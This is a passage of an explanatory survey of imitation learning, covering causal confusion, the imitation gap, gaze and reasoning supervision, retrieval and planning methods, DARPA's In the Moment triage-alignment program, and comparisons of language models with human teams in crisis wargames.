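Using only the survivors' records would not solve the problem. Two of the three survivors ran, so the policy would still give running a probability of 67 percent. To choose Dodge's action, it would need to predict that the main fire would overtake a runner and that burned grass would not burn again.

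## Experiments that teach an imitator the expert's cues and foresight

A record of what the men did at Mann Gulch would show that 15 of them ran, but not what they were looking at or what they expected the fire to do. Researchers have tried to give imitation learners more information of both kinds. Much of this work started from the simpler problem that a policy can learn to react to the wrong thing.

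### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Two networks learn to drive from the same recordings, one using images of the road and the dashboard, the other using only the road. The first learns to brake when the light is on. It matches the recordings well but drives badly, because the light is an effect of braking. This failure, now usually called causal confusion, occurs when a policy relies on a feature that accompanies the expert's action without causing it.

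Training favors the light because it predicts the driver's braking well. Suppose a recording has 1,000 video frames, and the driver brakes ten times for ten frames each. In each frame, the light shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, so it makes 20 errors and is 98 percent accurate. A rule based on pedestrians could easily score lower, since pedestrians can be small and hard to see. But a car that follows the light rule starts with the light off, so it never brakes and the light never comes on. If something else applied the brake, the car would never release it.

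More driving by the same person could have taught ALVINN to tell the road from the ditch, but it would not help an imitator distinguish braking from the brake light, because the light always comes on when the driver brakes.

De Haan and colleagues measured the effect that the dashboard example illustrates in three Atari games and two simple control tasks. They gave the policy its own previous action as an extra input, shown in the games as a small number on the screen. Policies with this input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as policies without it, or never caught up. In Pong, the policy that saw the number better predicted recorded play it had not trained on, but scored lower when it played. They also cite an earlier experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that saw where its car had recently been predicted the recorded driving better, but covered about half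 the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions. Someone who compared the policies on held-out records, the usual check, would therefore have chosen the worse driver.

Researchers disagree about the explanation. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) argues that the field has confused causality with covariate shift, the change in what a policy encounters once its own actions affect its surroundings. It proposes measuring that shift and adjusting for it. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) keeps the causal account, in which the hazard on the road is a hidden common cause of the braking and the light. On either account, the light is a reliable guide to braking only while the expert is driving.

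### When the expert knows more than the imitator

In the brake-light example, the learner can see the right cue. The problem is harder when the expert perceives something the learner cannot, a difference called the imitation gap. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that learns to pick fruit from people. A person reaches for a fruit that looks ripe and leaves it on the branch if it feels hard. The robot has no sense of touch, so it should turn doubtful fruit around and look at the other side. People never need to do this, so their demonstrations cannot teach it.

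Their main test is a version of an old puzzle with two doors. Behind one is gold, worth 10 points, and behind the other is a tiger, which costs 100. Listening at the doors costs 1 point. The expert knows where the tiger is and always opens the right door without listening. To an imitator, the expert seems to choose at random, so it does the same and scores (10 − 100)/2 = −45 on average. A learner that listens first, and always hears correctly, scores 10 − 1 = 9. (Both figures ignore the small discount that the original calculation applies to later rewards.)

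If the learner hears correctly only 85 percent of the time, listening once is not enough. Opening the indicated door would then give 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average. If the learner listens twice and hears the same result, it can be 97 percent sure, and opening the door would give about 6.7 on average. The expert was never uncertain, but how long the learner should listen depends on how uncertain it is.

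The proposed remedy has three phases:

1. The learner infers from the demonstrations what the expert was trying to achieve, here reaching the gold. It does not copy the actions.
2. The designer specifies which actions are acceptable ways of gathering information and roughly what they cost. This estimate is called a prior, because it does not come from the demonstrations.
3. The learner practices in a simulator until it has a policy that balances the cost of gathering information against the risk of acting on a wrong belief. It updates its belief after each observation.

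The resulting policy listened and then usually found the gold, but its behavior depended on the prior. It listened forever when the designer made listening as rewarding as gold, and listened too little when the prior penalized listening too heavily. In a larger maze, a range of intermediate values worked, while a policy without the prior began by picking a door at random.

This shows that a learner can benefit from doing something no expert demonstrated, but it worked only because the designer listed the safe ways of exploring in advance. Vuorio and colleagues also gave the program the correct method for updating its beliefs, which a real system would have to learn. The idea would apply to the ambulance desk in Wales, where a dispatcher who already knows that a team is about to become free does not phone to ask. The records therefore contain no such calls, and an imitator without that knowledge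 would have to be told that phoning is allowed and has little downside.

### Recording where experts look

If the cue is in the picture, the expert's eyes may reveal it. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded people's eye movements while they played 15 Atari games for 1,160 minutes and drove in a simulator for 71 minutes. For each frame, a computer made a map that was bright where the person was looking, with fainter spots for where they had just looked and were about to look. Training then minimized

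L = L_BC + λ·L_gaze,

where L_BC is the usual behavior cloning loss, L_gaze grows as the network's internal activity departs from the gaze map, and λ sets how much the second part counts. After training, the policy needs no eye tracker.

In the ordinary games, this raised scores by an average of 13 percent over behavior cloning. With the previous action displayed on the screen, as in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, the average gain was 27 percent, and scores rose in 14 of the 15 games. In Qbert, however, gaze recovered only part of the loss. Displaying the previous action cut the cloned policy's score from about 8,600 to 3,600, and gaze raised it to 5,800.

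In the driving simulator, the gain was 8.2 percent on routes from the demonstrations and 8.5 percent on routes with new combinations of weather and lighting. That is encouraging, but the researchers trained only one policy per method, so part of the difference could be luck. (The abstract's larger figures, 179 and 76 percent, compare these gains with the gains of other methods.)

Percentage gains of this kind can vary widely between experiments. *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (2020) reported that an earlier gaze method beat behavior cloning by 571 percent in Atari games that showed the previous action on the screen. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues tried that method on their own recordings, the average gain was 0.8 percent. The 571 percent figure could reflect a modest improvement if the cloned policy in that comparison was very weak.

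The best evidence from real robots comes from *GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). Twenty people recorded 12,000 demonstrations by operating robot arms remotely while an eye tracker recorded where they looked on the robot's camera feed. The researchers trained the π0.5 policy with and without gaze and gave each version 100 trials on each of 18 tasks, such as opening a rice cooker or placing a syringe on a tray. In half of the trials they changed the scene, for example by moving the objects or adding unfamiliar ones nearby. Gaze raised the success rate from 55.8 to 66.8 percent in standard trials and from 40.3 to 50.3 percent in changed scenes. Because the two gains were similar, changing the scene lowered the success rate by about as much with gaze as without it.

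On six of the tasks, the policy succeeded in 59.5 percent of trials without gaze and 73.5 percent with it. When software guessed where a person would look, the policy succeeded in 67.2 percent, so more than half of the benefit was available without recording anyone's eyes. When the researchers made the gaze term count 10,000 times as much, it overrode the expert's actions and success fell to 38 percent.

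The recording equipment also affects where demonstrators look. In *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues, 2025), people moved cutlery with their own hands and through various devices. They mostly looked at the object or its destination when using their hands, but looked at the gripper much more when controlling a separate robot arm, probably because they could not feel what it was doing. The researchers then trained policies to pick up a fork and place it in a cup, using the same robot demonstrations for every policy and changing only the source of the gaze data.

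| Source of gaze data | Pick, familiar scene | Place, familiar scene | Pick, with distracting objects | Place, with distracting objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| Own hands | 12 | 16 | 11 | 13 |
| Hand-held gripper | 12 | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| Control arm alone | 6 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Control arm moving a separate robot | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Gaze from natural movement helped most when there were distracting objects, and gaze from remote control was worse than using no gaze. The second result seems to conflict with the results of Pani and colleagues, whose demonstrators also worked by remote control. A likely reason is that Ishida and colleagues used gaze more forcefully, by blending a pattern over the parts of the image away from the predicted gaze point. If that point is on the gripper, the pattern may hide the fork from the policy. With only 16 trials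 per cell, the smaller differences in the table are weak evidence.

Gaze data shows where the expert looked, which can help a learner find cues that the camera recorded but nobody labeled. It doesn't show what the expert concluded, and it would have missed the heat and quiet that warned the captain above the basement fire.

### Recording reasons

Someone who explains an action can mention things that have no location in an image. In 2023, Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune trained an imitator on such explanations, a method they called Thought Cloning. One part of the system learned to write a short thought at each step, and another learned to choose an action from that thought and the current view. The task was to follow written instructions in a simulated grid of rooms. The system learned faster than behavior cloning, and its advantage grew as the test tasks became less like the training tasks.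 But the demonstrator was a program rather than a person. The researchers translated its internal state into sentences, so every recorded thought gave the true reason for the action.

Embodied chain-of-thought reasoning, a method for robot arms that Michał Zawalski and colleagues published in 2024, trains a policy to write out a plan, the current subtask and the positions of relevant objects before it moves. It raised OpenVLA's success rate by 28 percentage points on tests with unfamiliar objects, scenes and instructions. Other AI models wrote the reasoning used for training from recordings of the robot, so it gives a plausible explanation of each movement but may not match what the human operator was thinking.

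Both experiments suggest that an intermediate step in words helps a policy generalize. Neither tests whether experts could pass on tacit knowledge by giving their own reasons, and the neonatal nurses could not readily put such knowledge into words. Spoken reasons should be more useful when the expert knows the purpose of a rule, as Michael Day did when he let boats exceed their passenger limits on September 11.

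### Asking the expert

An expert can also correct the learner's own mistakes, as in DAgger. De Haan and colleagues tried to get more from each correction by using it to find out which cues matter:

1. A program breaks each observation into separate features, such as 30 numbers that together describe a Pong screen.
2. A single network learns to imitate the expert with any subset of these features switched off. With 30 features, there are about a billion subsets.
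3. The network practices the task with random subsets. The program picks out the situations where different subsets lead to the most different actions, and asks the expert what to do in those.
4. The program scores subsets by how well they predict the expert's answers, estimates from the scores how much each feature helps or hurts, and keeps the features that help.

If one version of the policy brakes for the light and another brakes for the pedestrian, the most useful question is what to do when the light is on and the road is empty. This resembles the "what if" questions researchers asked nurses and fire commanders, except that the learner chooses the question.

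The method found the right features in the two simple control tasks with far fewer answers than DAgger, which needed hundreds in one task and tens of thousands in the other to do as well. It did not work in the Atari games, so de Haan and colleagues had to let the different versions play and compare their final scores. The demonstrators were also programs, which can answer any number of questions.

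Both methods have drawbacks in emergencies. Comparing final scores means letting policies that rely on the wrong cues fail. Asking the expert avoids those failures, but someone must first create the situation to ask about, and de Haan and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations a learner could reach. A simulator could stage those situations safely if its designers already knew which cues to include.

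### Acting from the nearest demonstrations

The fire commanders in the 1985 study recognized most situations as familiar types and adapted the typical action. DARP (difference-aware retrieval policies), a method that Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues presented in *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026), does something loosely similar. An ordinary cloned policy no longer uses its demonstrations once training is over. DARP keeps them and consults them before every action:

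1. It finds the k recorded moments that most resemble the present one, usually taking into account the moments just before as well.
2. It calculates how each of them differs from the present.
3. For each recorded moment, a network receives the situation, the expert's action and the difference, and proposes an action for the present.
4. DARP averages the proposals and acts.

In symbols, the action is

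â = (1/k) Σ f(sᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ − s),

where s is the present situation, sᵢ and aᵢ are a recorded situation and the expert's action in it, and f is the network. Training follows the same steps for situations in the demonstrations and adjusts f until the average matches what the expert did.

Suppose a car is 1.2 meters left of the center of its lane. In one recorded moment, the driver steered 4 degrees to the right when the car was 0.5 meters left of center, and in another, 8 degrees when it was 1 meter left. Copying the nearest case gives 8 degrees, and averaging the two gives 6. A network that has learned to add 8 degrees for each extra meter will adjust both recorded angles to 9.6 degrees.

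Pfeifer and colleagues report improvements of 15 to 46 percent over behavior cloning. These appear to be percentage points of success, although the largest gain in their tables is 48. In simulation, a robot arm closed a drawer in 85 percent of trials, compared with 54 percent for behavior cloning, and threaded a needle-like tool through a ring in 63 percent, compared with 37 percent. A real arm screwed a leg into a table in 92 percent of 50 trials, compared with 44 percent. Trained policies produced most of the demonstrations for the simulated tasks. On a block-stacking task where people provided the demonstrations, the success rate was 60 percent, compared with 45 percent for behavior cloning.

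The researchers looked at six runs in which DARP succeeded and the cloned policy failed. When the two runs diverged, the situation was rarer than 99 percent of those in the demonstrations, but it differed from the nearest recorded situations in ordinary ways. DARP was therefore slightly outside its data and could use adjustments it had already learned. In another test, DARP took over from a failing policy at various points. It could usually recover early in a stacking attempt, but not after about the middle.

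One concern is that similar situations sometimes need opposite actions. An experiment tested this in a maze where nearby points could require movement in opposite directions. DARP reached the goal in 57 percent of attempts and the cloned policy in 25 percent, so the recorded differences helped, but DARP still failed often.

On the stacking task, DARP worked best with about 500 neighbors out of 4,200 recorded moments, and did worse than behavior cloning when it used only a few. Using that many neighbors is closer to the commanders' general sense of a typical fire than to remembering one particular fire. But the resemblance is limited, because many of the 500 moments may be fractions of a second apart in the same runs.

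A commander who recognizes a type of fire also knows what to aim for, what to watch and what should happen next, but DARP produces only an action. DARP measures similarity with a general-purpose distance, whereas the chief at the burning tanker knew that one detail, the direction of the split in the tank, changed the danger. DARP also always finds k neighbors, even when none is relevant, so it has no way to recognize that a case fits no known type.

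### Searching for a recovery

Commanders with time to spare imagine an action before taking it. SAILOR, the method that Jain and colleagues compared with behavior cloning, also imagines the results of its actions. Its training goes as follows:

1. A base policy learns from the demonstrations by behavior cloning.
2. The base policy practices the task and makes mistakes. The computer records these attempts.
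3. From the demonstrations and the attempts together, one network (the world model) learns to predict what each action leads to. Another (the reward model) learns to give high scores to situations typical of the expert and low scores to those typical of the learner. A third kind of network, the critic, estimates the scores that lie beyond the end of a plan.
4. The whole system practices, and the networks continue to learn from its attempts. From time to time, the base policy also trains on the system's corrected actions.

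To choose an action, the base policy proposes a plan of eight steps. SAILOR tries out 256 random changes to the plan in the world model and scores each version by

R(z₀) + γR(z₁) + … + γ⁷R(z₇) + γ⁸V(z₈),

where z₀ to z₈ are the imagined situations, R is the reward model's score, V is the critic's estimate and γ is 0.997, which makes later steps count slightly less. It then tries new changes similar to the best ones, for six rounds in all. Finally, it carries out only the first step of the resulting plan, looks at what happened and plans again.

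Jain and colleagues tested SAILOR on 12 simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door or putting a can in a bin, and it outperformed the cloned policies on all of them. They also let the base policy run until it failed, went back to a moment when the task could still succeed, and let SAILOR continue from there. In the runs they show, the reward model's score fell when the base policy narrowly missed hanging up a tool, and SAILOR avoided the same mistake.

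SAILOR needs no corrections from experts, but it needs between 100,000 and 500,000 steps of practice per task. An attempt at the can task lasts at most 200 steps, so 500,000 steps amount to at least 2,500 attempts. A simulated arm can drop a can thousands of times, but practicing that much on a burning oil tank would require a simulator that already predicts how oil fires behave.

SAILOR also simulates 1,536 versions of a plan before each step and looks for the best, whereas a commander takes the first action that seems good enough. More importantly, its world model is accurate only near situations that the expert or the learner has already visited. The lieutenant on the highway overpass had the same weakness when he failed to foresee that the ladder belt would slip. SAILOR partly guards against errors in the world model by training five critics and marking down plans on which they disagree.

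The reward model also hinders improvisation because it favors situations that resemble the demonstrations. If a system had learned from firefighters who always escaped by running, its reward model would probably give a low score to lying down in the ashes of a second fire, even if its world model correctly predicted that the first fire would pass.

### How new the test situations were

Most of these tests varied a task the learner already knew. The robot arms had to handle moved cups and unfamiliar objects on the table, and the simulated cars had to drive in new weather. Some of these changes required a different movement, but the goal and the general procedure stayed the same. DARP and SAILOR mainly had to recover from small departures within a known task. The games that displayed the previous action gave the learner a misleading cue during training, but the right way to play never changed.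 No test put people at risk or required the learner to invent a procedure under time pressure.

The two-door puzzle came closest to an unprecedented situation in one respect, because copying the expert was wrong and the learner had to do something the expert never did. But its designers knew what was missing and built the alternative into the puzzle.

A harder test would leave one type of emergency out of the training data. For example, researchers could train a simulated fire captain on many ordinary house fires, with records of the heat, the sound and the effect of the water, and then test it on a basement fire. DARP would probably retrieve ordinary fires and keep spraying. SAILOR's world model might predict that the room would cool, but if the room stayed hot, the method has no step that treats a failed prediction as a reason to leave. The test should also include harmless fires that are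 unusually hot or quiet, because a system that ordered everyone out of every strange fire would pass the basement test even if it couldn't tell dangerous fires from harmless ones.

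## DARPA's triage program: modeling how a particular medic would choose

Researchers could count successes in those experiments by checking whether the robot arms closed the drawer. But two good medics can disagree about which of two casualties to treat first, and later events may not show who was right. In March 2022, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced In the Moment, a program on such decisions. Its researchers try to model how a particular medic would choose, then test whether medics would delegate these decisions to a system whose choices resemble their own.

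### Decisions without a right answer

Engineers usually test AI systems against answers that people agree on. DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), the program's call for proposals, concerns decisions where trusted experts often disagree, no right answer exists, and time and resources are short. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) explains that the program instead takes its evaluation method from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where an organ ends, so researchers compare a computer's outline with the range of outlines that experts draw. If it usually falls within that range, they consider it comparable to human work.

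In the Moment applies this idea to decision-maker attributes, which are characteristics that shape a person's difficult decisions, such as their values and how much information they want before acting. DARPA's *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) specifies that these attributes do not include an expert's competence or expertise. Researchers place each expert on a scale for one or more attributes. A system is aligned with the expert if its choices put it in a similar position.

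The call for proposals describes two possible uses. Soldiers with little medical training could get triage decisions modeled on a group of experienced medics. The commander of a field hospital, who is responsible for every decision made there, could adjust a system to his or her preferences and then let it work alone. DARPA therefore excluded methods that need a person to make the difficult decisions while the system is running.

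The program also excluded research on sensing and perception, and instead gave the systems a written description of each situation. By the time the systems start, someone has already noticed the relevant cues, which was the hardest task for the neonatal nurses.

### Measuring a medic's preferences

The main experiment has four steps:

1. A medic answers a series of dilemmas, choosing each time from a fixed list of options.
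2. Researchers estimate the medic's attributes from the answers.
3. They set a language model to match a target profile. The aligned version gets the available target most like the medic, and the misaligned version gets the one least like the medic. A baseline version gets no target.
4. The medic reviews the decisions of each version, rates how much he or she trusts it, and chooses which version to delegate to.

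DARPA's design keeps the medic from knowing which version made which decisions. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, describe an experiment with four attributes:

- **Merit focus:** how much the medic gives priority to patients according to their moral responsibility for what happened
- **Affiliation focus:** how much the medic gives priority to patients according to their connection with the medic's own military unit
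- **Personal safety:** how much the medic puts his or her own safety first when there is danger during triage
- **Search or stay:** how much the medic prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones already found

Researchers chose the attributes before they wrote the dilemmas. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) based an earlier set of six attributes on published research and interviews with triage experts. Those interviews used the same family of methods as the interviews with neonatal nurses.

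In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) estimated that an accurate profile of a medic would take 30 to 50 questions per scenario. They used far fewer and smoothed each medic's answers into a probability distribution, which also shows how consistent the medic is. They compared medics with systems using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which, measured in bits, is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For example, if a medic chooses to save the larger group in 80 percent of dilemmas and a system does so in 20 percent, the divergence is about 0.28.

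### The thief and the bystander

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) shows how a setting can change a decision. ALIGN is Kitware software that steers a language model with written instructions. In the paper's example, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief. The thief's injuries are worse, and the system must decide whom to treat.

Under the baseline instructions, which were to reason step by step from established medical knowledge, the model chose the thief because of the severity of the injuries. Under the aligned instructions, which were to put a high emphasis on moral deservingness (close to merit focus), the same model chose the other person for having more "moral merit". A third set of instructions, for a medic who cares little about deservingness, directs the model to decide by medical urgency or other factors unrelated to the patient's conduct.

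This kind of imitation is much more compressed than behavior cloning, because the medic's answers only determine a target and everything else comes from the language model's earlier training.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested four language models on a set of such dilemmas, with high and low settings for each of six attributes. An answer counted as correct if it matched the setting, whether or not it would be good for the patients. A model that ignores the setting answers the same way both times and scores about 50 percent. With aligned instructions, the models averaged between 66 and 75 percent. Kaleido, a model built to judge how actions relate to values, reached 83 percent.

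A later Kitware method, which Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, describe, no longer lets the language model choose. The model sees five similar examples and scores each option from 0 to 1 on each attribute. A formula then picks the option with the smallest distance from the target:

d = √Σ(sᵢ − tᵢ)²

Here sᵢ is the option's score on attribute i, and tᵢ is the target value. Suppose the thief belongs to the medic's own unit, and the medic's profile is 0.8 for merit focus and 0.2 for affiliation focus. Suppose also that treating the thief scores 0.1 for merit and 1 for affiliation, while treating the bystander scores 0.9 and 0. The distance is √(0.7² + 0.8²), or about 1.06, for the thief and about 0.22 for the bystander, so the system treats the bystander. For a medic with a merit focus of 0.3 and an affiliation focus of 0.9, the distances are about 0.22 for the thief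 and 1.08 for the bystander, so the system treats the thief.

The method makes it easy to see why the system chose as it did. But the severity of the thief's injuries does not appear in the formula, so it can affect the decision only if one of the attributes covers it or the language model considers it when scoring. Adams and colleagues tested the method on moral questions and chatbot answers, but Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes using the same approach for military triage.

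### What the military medics preferred

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii, and reported results for 64 of them. Most recruits were combat medics, and the others included nurses, paramedics and physician assistants.

The medics trusted a system more when its decisions were closer to their own preferences. The correlation was 0.22 when the system matched a single attribute and 0.23 when it matched several, so alignment accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in trust. Yet when the medics had to choose between the aligned version and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85 percent of the time.

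The two results are compatible, because a trust rating also depends on how readily a person trusts anyone. Suppose one medic gives the aligned version a 3 and the baseline a 2, while another gives them a 5 and a 4. Both would delegate to the aligned version, even though the second medic rates the baseline higher than the first rates the aligned version. A direct choice removes this difference between people, but it counts a slight preference as much as a firm one.

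The 85 percent equals the program's target for its second phase. The preliminary targets also included an intraclass correlation of 0.5 between alignment and trust. An intraclass correlation is normally no higher than the ordinary correlation for the same data, so the ordinary correlation of 0.22 suggests the program was well short of that target.

Earlier experiments were less successful. Cohn and colleagues studied two other attributes, how much a medic values saving the most lives and how much they value the survivors' later quality of life. In a test with 32 medics, nurses, doctors and paramedics, alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. After they made the scenarios clearer, partly by adding injury severity scores, alignment predicted trust for the number of lives but not for quality of life. When they changed how they measured the attributes and reanalyzed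 the same data, alignment predicted trust for both. The changes were reasonable, but researchers who revise an analysis after seeing a disappointing result are more likely to find a link by chance. The experiment with 64 medics is better evidence because it found a link with new participants and different attributes.

People without medical training show a similar effect. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, gave triage dilemmas to 263 civilians, then showed them a decision-maker that had made either the same choice or the opposite one in a similar case. The correlation between agreement and trust was 0.22 among participants from one website and 0.15 among those from another. Medics may therefore trust an aligned system largely because people tend to trust anyone who chooses as they would, rather than because they recognize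 good medicine.

McVay and colleagues also tested whether the attributes predict behavior in a more open virtual-reality triage exercise, where participants weren't given a list of options. They report that the earlier answers predicted the order in which participants treated casualties, whom they evacuated, how they tagged casualties and how they responded to a threat. This makes it less likely that the dilemmas measured only how people answer questionnaires. However, the researchers don't give effect sizes, so the predictions could be too weak to be useful in practice.

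### Trials in Britain and a move to cyber defense

In October 2025 the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials with DARPA's methods at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* lists merit focus, affiliation focus, and the quality and quantity of life among the factors. Researchers measured the medics' preferences on a computer and then in virtual reality. The medics next reviewed the decisions of a "lead medic", an AI system either aligned or misaligned with them, and said whether they would delegate to it. They learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Dstl published this account in March 2026 without results.

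Hiding the AI makes the comparison fairer, because an aversion to machines cannot affect the ratings. But a medic in the field would know that an AI was involved, and it is hard to predict what difference that would make. Smith and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred humans for life-and-death decisions and another in which they were more willing to delegate to an AI.

The program has extended its second phase to cyber defense. According to Kitware, the system must balance the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. For example, taking a hacked hospital server offline protects patients' records but leaves doctors without them. Merit focus and affiliation focus have no obvious counterpart on a computer network. Success would therefore show that researchers can repeat the procedure with new attributes, but not that a medic's measured preferences apply outside medicine.

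### Competence as a separate requirement

None of these experiments measured whether patients would survive. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not link their results to clinical benefit. The delegation experiments measured medics' willingness to hand over a decision. That willingness is a judgment about the system, and even experts' confidence in their own judgments is a poor guide to accuracy.

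The program answers that competence is a separate requirement. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, writes that AI researchers often base trust on technical performance such as error rates, while this program focuses on human characteristics. McVay and colleagues call the aim "AI beyond competence". On this view, engineers would test a system's medical skill in the ordinary way, and alignment would matter only for choices that medical skill doesn't settle. DARPA's *When should machines decide?* (2024) likewise describes the goal as AI that people are willing to trust and would "not be foolish" to trust.

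This reply works for some choices. If two patients have equally serious injuries and equal chances of survival, medical knowledge doesn't determine whom to treat first, and a medic might reasonably want the system to share their priorities. The thief's case is different because he is more badly hurt than the bystander. If the bystander is treated first, the thief could die, and that choice would be a mistake under a test of competence based on severity. Someone therefore has to decide which choices to treat as matters of competence and which as matters of preference.

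Cohn and colleagues propose that alignment should add to official medical standards without overriding them. They warn that a system aligned with a medic who cares strongly about quality of life might give low priority to patients with severe disabilities. Their proposal would prevent some of this harm, but it also limits which decisions alignment can affect. For example, if the standard is to treat the worst injured first, a medic's merit focus would make no difference in the thief's case.

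A medic's choice to search for other casualties or stay with a patient is also hard to interpret, because it depends on both what the medic values and what the medic expects to find. Suppose staying would raise the patient's chance of survival by 30 percentage points, while searching would offer a 20 percent chance of finding someone whose chance of survival the medic could raise by 60 points, an average gain of 12 points. A medic who only wants to save as many lives as possible stays. If the chance of finding someone is 70 percent, the average gain from searching is 42 points, and the same medic searches. The medic's values are the same in both cases, but a researcher who saw only the choices might record two different preferences. The choice can also be better or worse depending on how many casualties are out there.

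### A consideration that no attribute covers

The attributes can help with some new situations, because a language model can read about patients it has never encountered, score the options on those attributes and apply the same preferences. A policy that had only copied choices between particular patients might fail when the injuries or the setting changed. The attributes should help most with new combinations of familiar considerations, such as a thief who is also a member of the medic's unit.

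This approach works only if a medic's preferences stay the same across situations. Cohn and colleagues argue that they do, even when behavior changes. A medic who wants to save the most lives may first treat patients with good chances of survival and later turn to the most critical ones. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test unless researchers predict in advance which changes in behavior a stable preference would produce. In its call for proposals, DARPA expected that attributes might change across scenarios, and in September 2025 it was still looking for a set that generalizes.

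Even perfectly stable preferences would not settle a case that raises a new consideration. For example, one of two casualties might be contaminated with a chemical that could spread to the other patients in the tent. The medic has protective clothing, so the medic's own safety is not at risk, and the casualties are equal in merit and affiliation. Both options are then equally far from the medic's profile, so the formula favors neither. If the contaminated patient were slightly closer on merit, that difference would decide the choice, although most medics would probably think first about the contamination.

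Like two experts with identical records, two medics with identical scores could still disagree about how much risk to impose on the other patients. Measuring a fifth attribute would capture this difference, but someone would have to think of that attribute before the emergency.

Detailed written instructions might do better than the distance formula here, because the language model could take the contamination into account in its reasoning. But even an excellent decision would reflect the model's general training rather than what the researchers had measured about the medic. The medic's earlier agreement with the system on thieves and comrades would be weak evidence of agreement about contamination. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* tested one attribute at a time, so its dilemmas could not show how a person weighs something outside the set of attributes.

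The fixed list of options is another limit. Smith and colleagues give the example of Sunrise Hospital in Las Vegas, which received more than 200 gunshot victims after a mass shooting in 2017. They argue that its staff had little experience with the problem and had to innovate. Ranking options by how well they fit a doctor's preferences can help only if someone has already thought of the right option. For example, a list of the usual ways to escape a fire would not have included the escape fire lit at Mann Gulch.

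These limits matter most when a commander adjusts a system in advance and then leaves it to work alone. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person deciding whether to delegate should consider an agent's values, its accuracy and the actions available to it. Trusting an agent with any problem requires nearly perfect agreement on values and complete trust in its accuracy. A commander who delegates only choices between patients with similar injuries can accept much less of both. The system would then have to recognize other kinds of cases and hand them back, but the distance formula always picks an option, even when the nearest one is far from the commander's profile.

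## Language models and human experts in simulated crises

The medics in DARPA's trials judged choices that a system had already made. Another way to compare people with machines is to put both in the same simulated crisis and record what each decides. Armed forces have long used wargames, in which players make decisions in a simulated conflict, to prepare for wars that have never happened. The situation can be new to every player, although its parts (ships, threats, allies) are familiar.

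### A misfire near Taiwan

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, ran such a game with 214 people from the military, intelligence agencies, government and universities, in 48 teams. (The earlier conference version gives the number of people as 107.) Each team advised the US President in a fictional crisis set in 2026, in which an American aircraft carrier and its escorts faced many small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. The President's priorities, in order, were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis. In the first move, the team recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the team learned that the President had used the weapon anyway and that a misfire had caused casualties on the Chinese boats. The two moves offered 21 possible actions, and the designers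 made sure none was clearly best.

The researchers gave the same briefings to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each model wrote a discussion among six team members and then the team's decisions, for 80 games per setup. People and models never played against each other.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the human teams did. The count was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. These counts are rough, because "about as often" means only that the difference was not statistically significant, and 48 human teams are too few to detect moderate differences. In the first move, all three models were more likely than people to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the new weapon for automated targeting.

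The researchers ran the game with and without the President's priorities to test the effect of instructions. GPT-3.5 fired at the Chinese vessels more often when given the priorities, even though one priority was to avoid escalation. It may have given more weight to protecting American lives. GPT-4 and GPT-4o became less likely to insist on holding fire, but not significantly more likely to shoot.

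Descriptions of the team members made no detectable difference to the team's choices. A team of "strict pacifists" chose much the same actions as a team of "aggressive sociopaths". The simulated members also rarely disagreed, which is a serious gap in an imitation of a command team. On the Vincennes, one officer objected that the airplane might be a commercial aircraft, and a simulated team that always agrees would have nobody to raise that objection.

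### Newer models and student players

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), Solopova, Skorik and colleagues made a similar comparison with six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. The human players were groups of MBA students, not experts. The scenarios covered the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and a wildfire in the United States. In each round, every country, company or agency made one economic, one security and one political choice, with three to six options for each.

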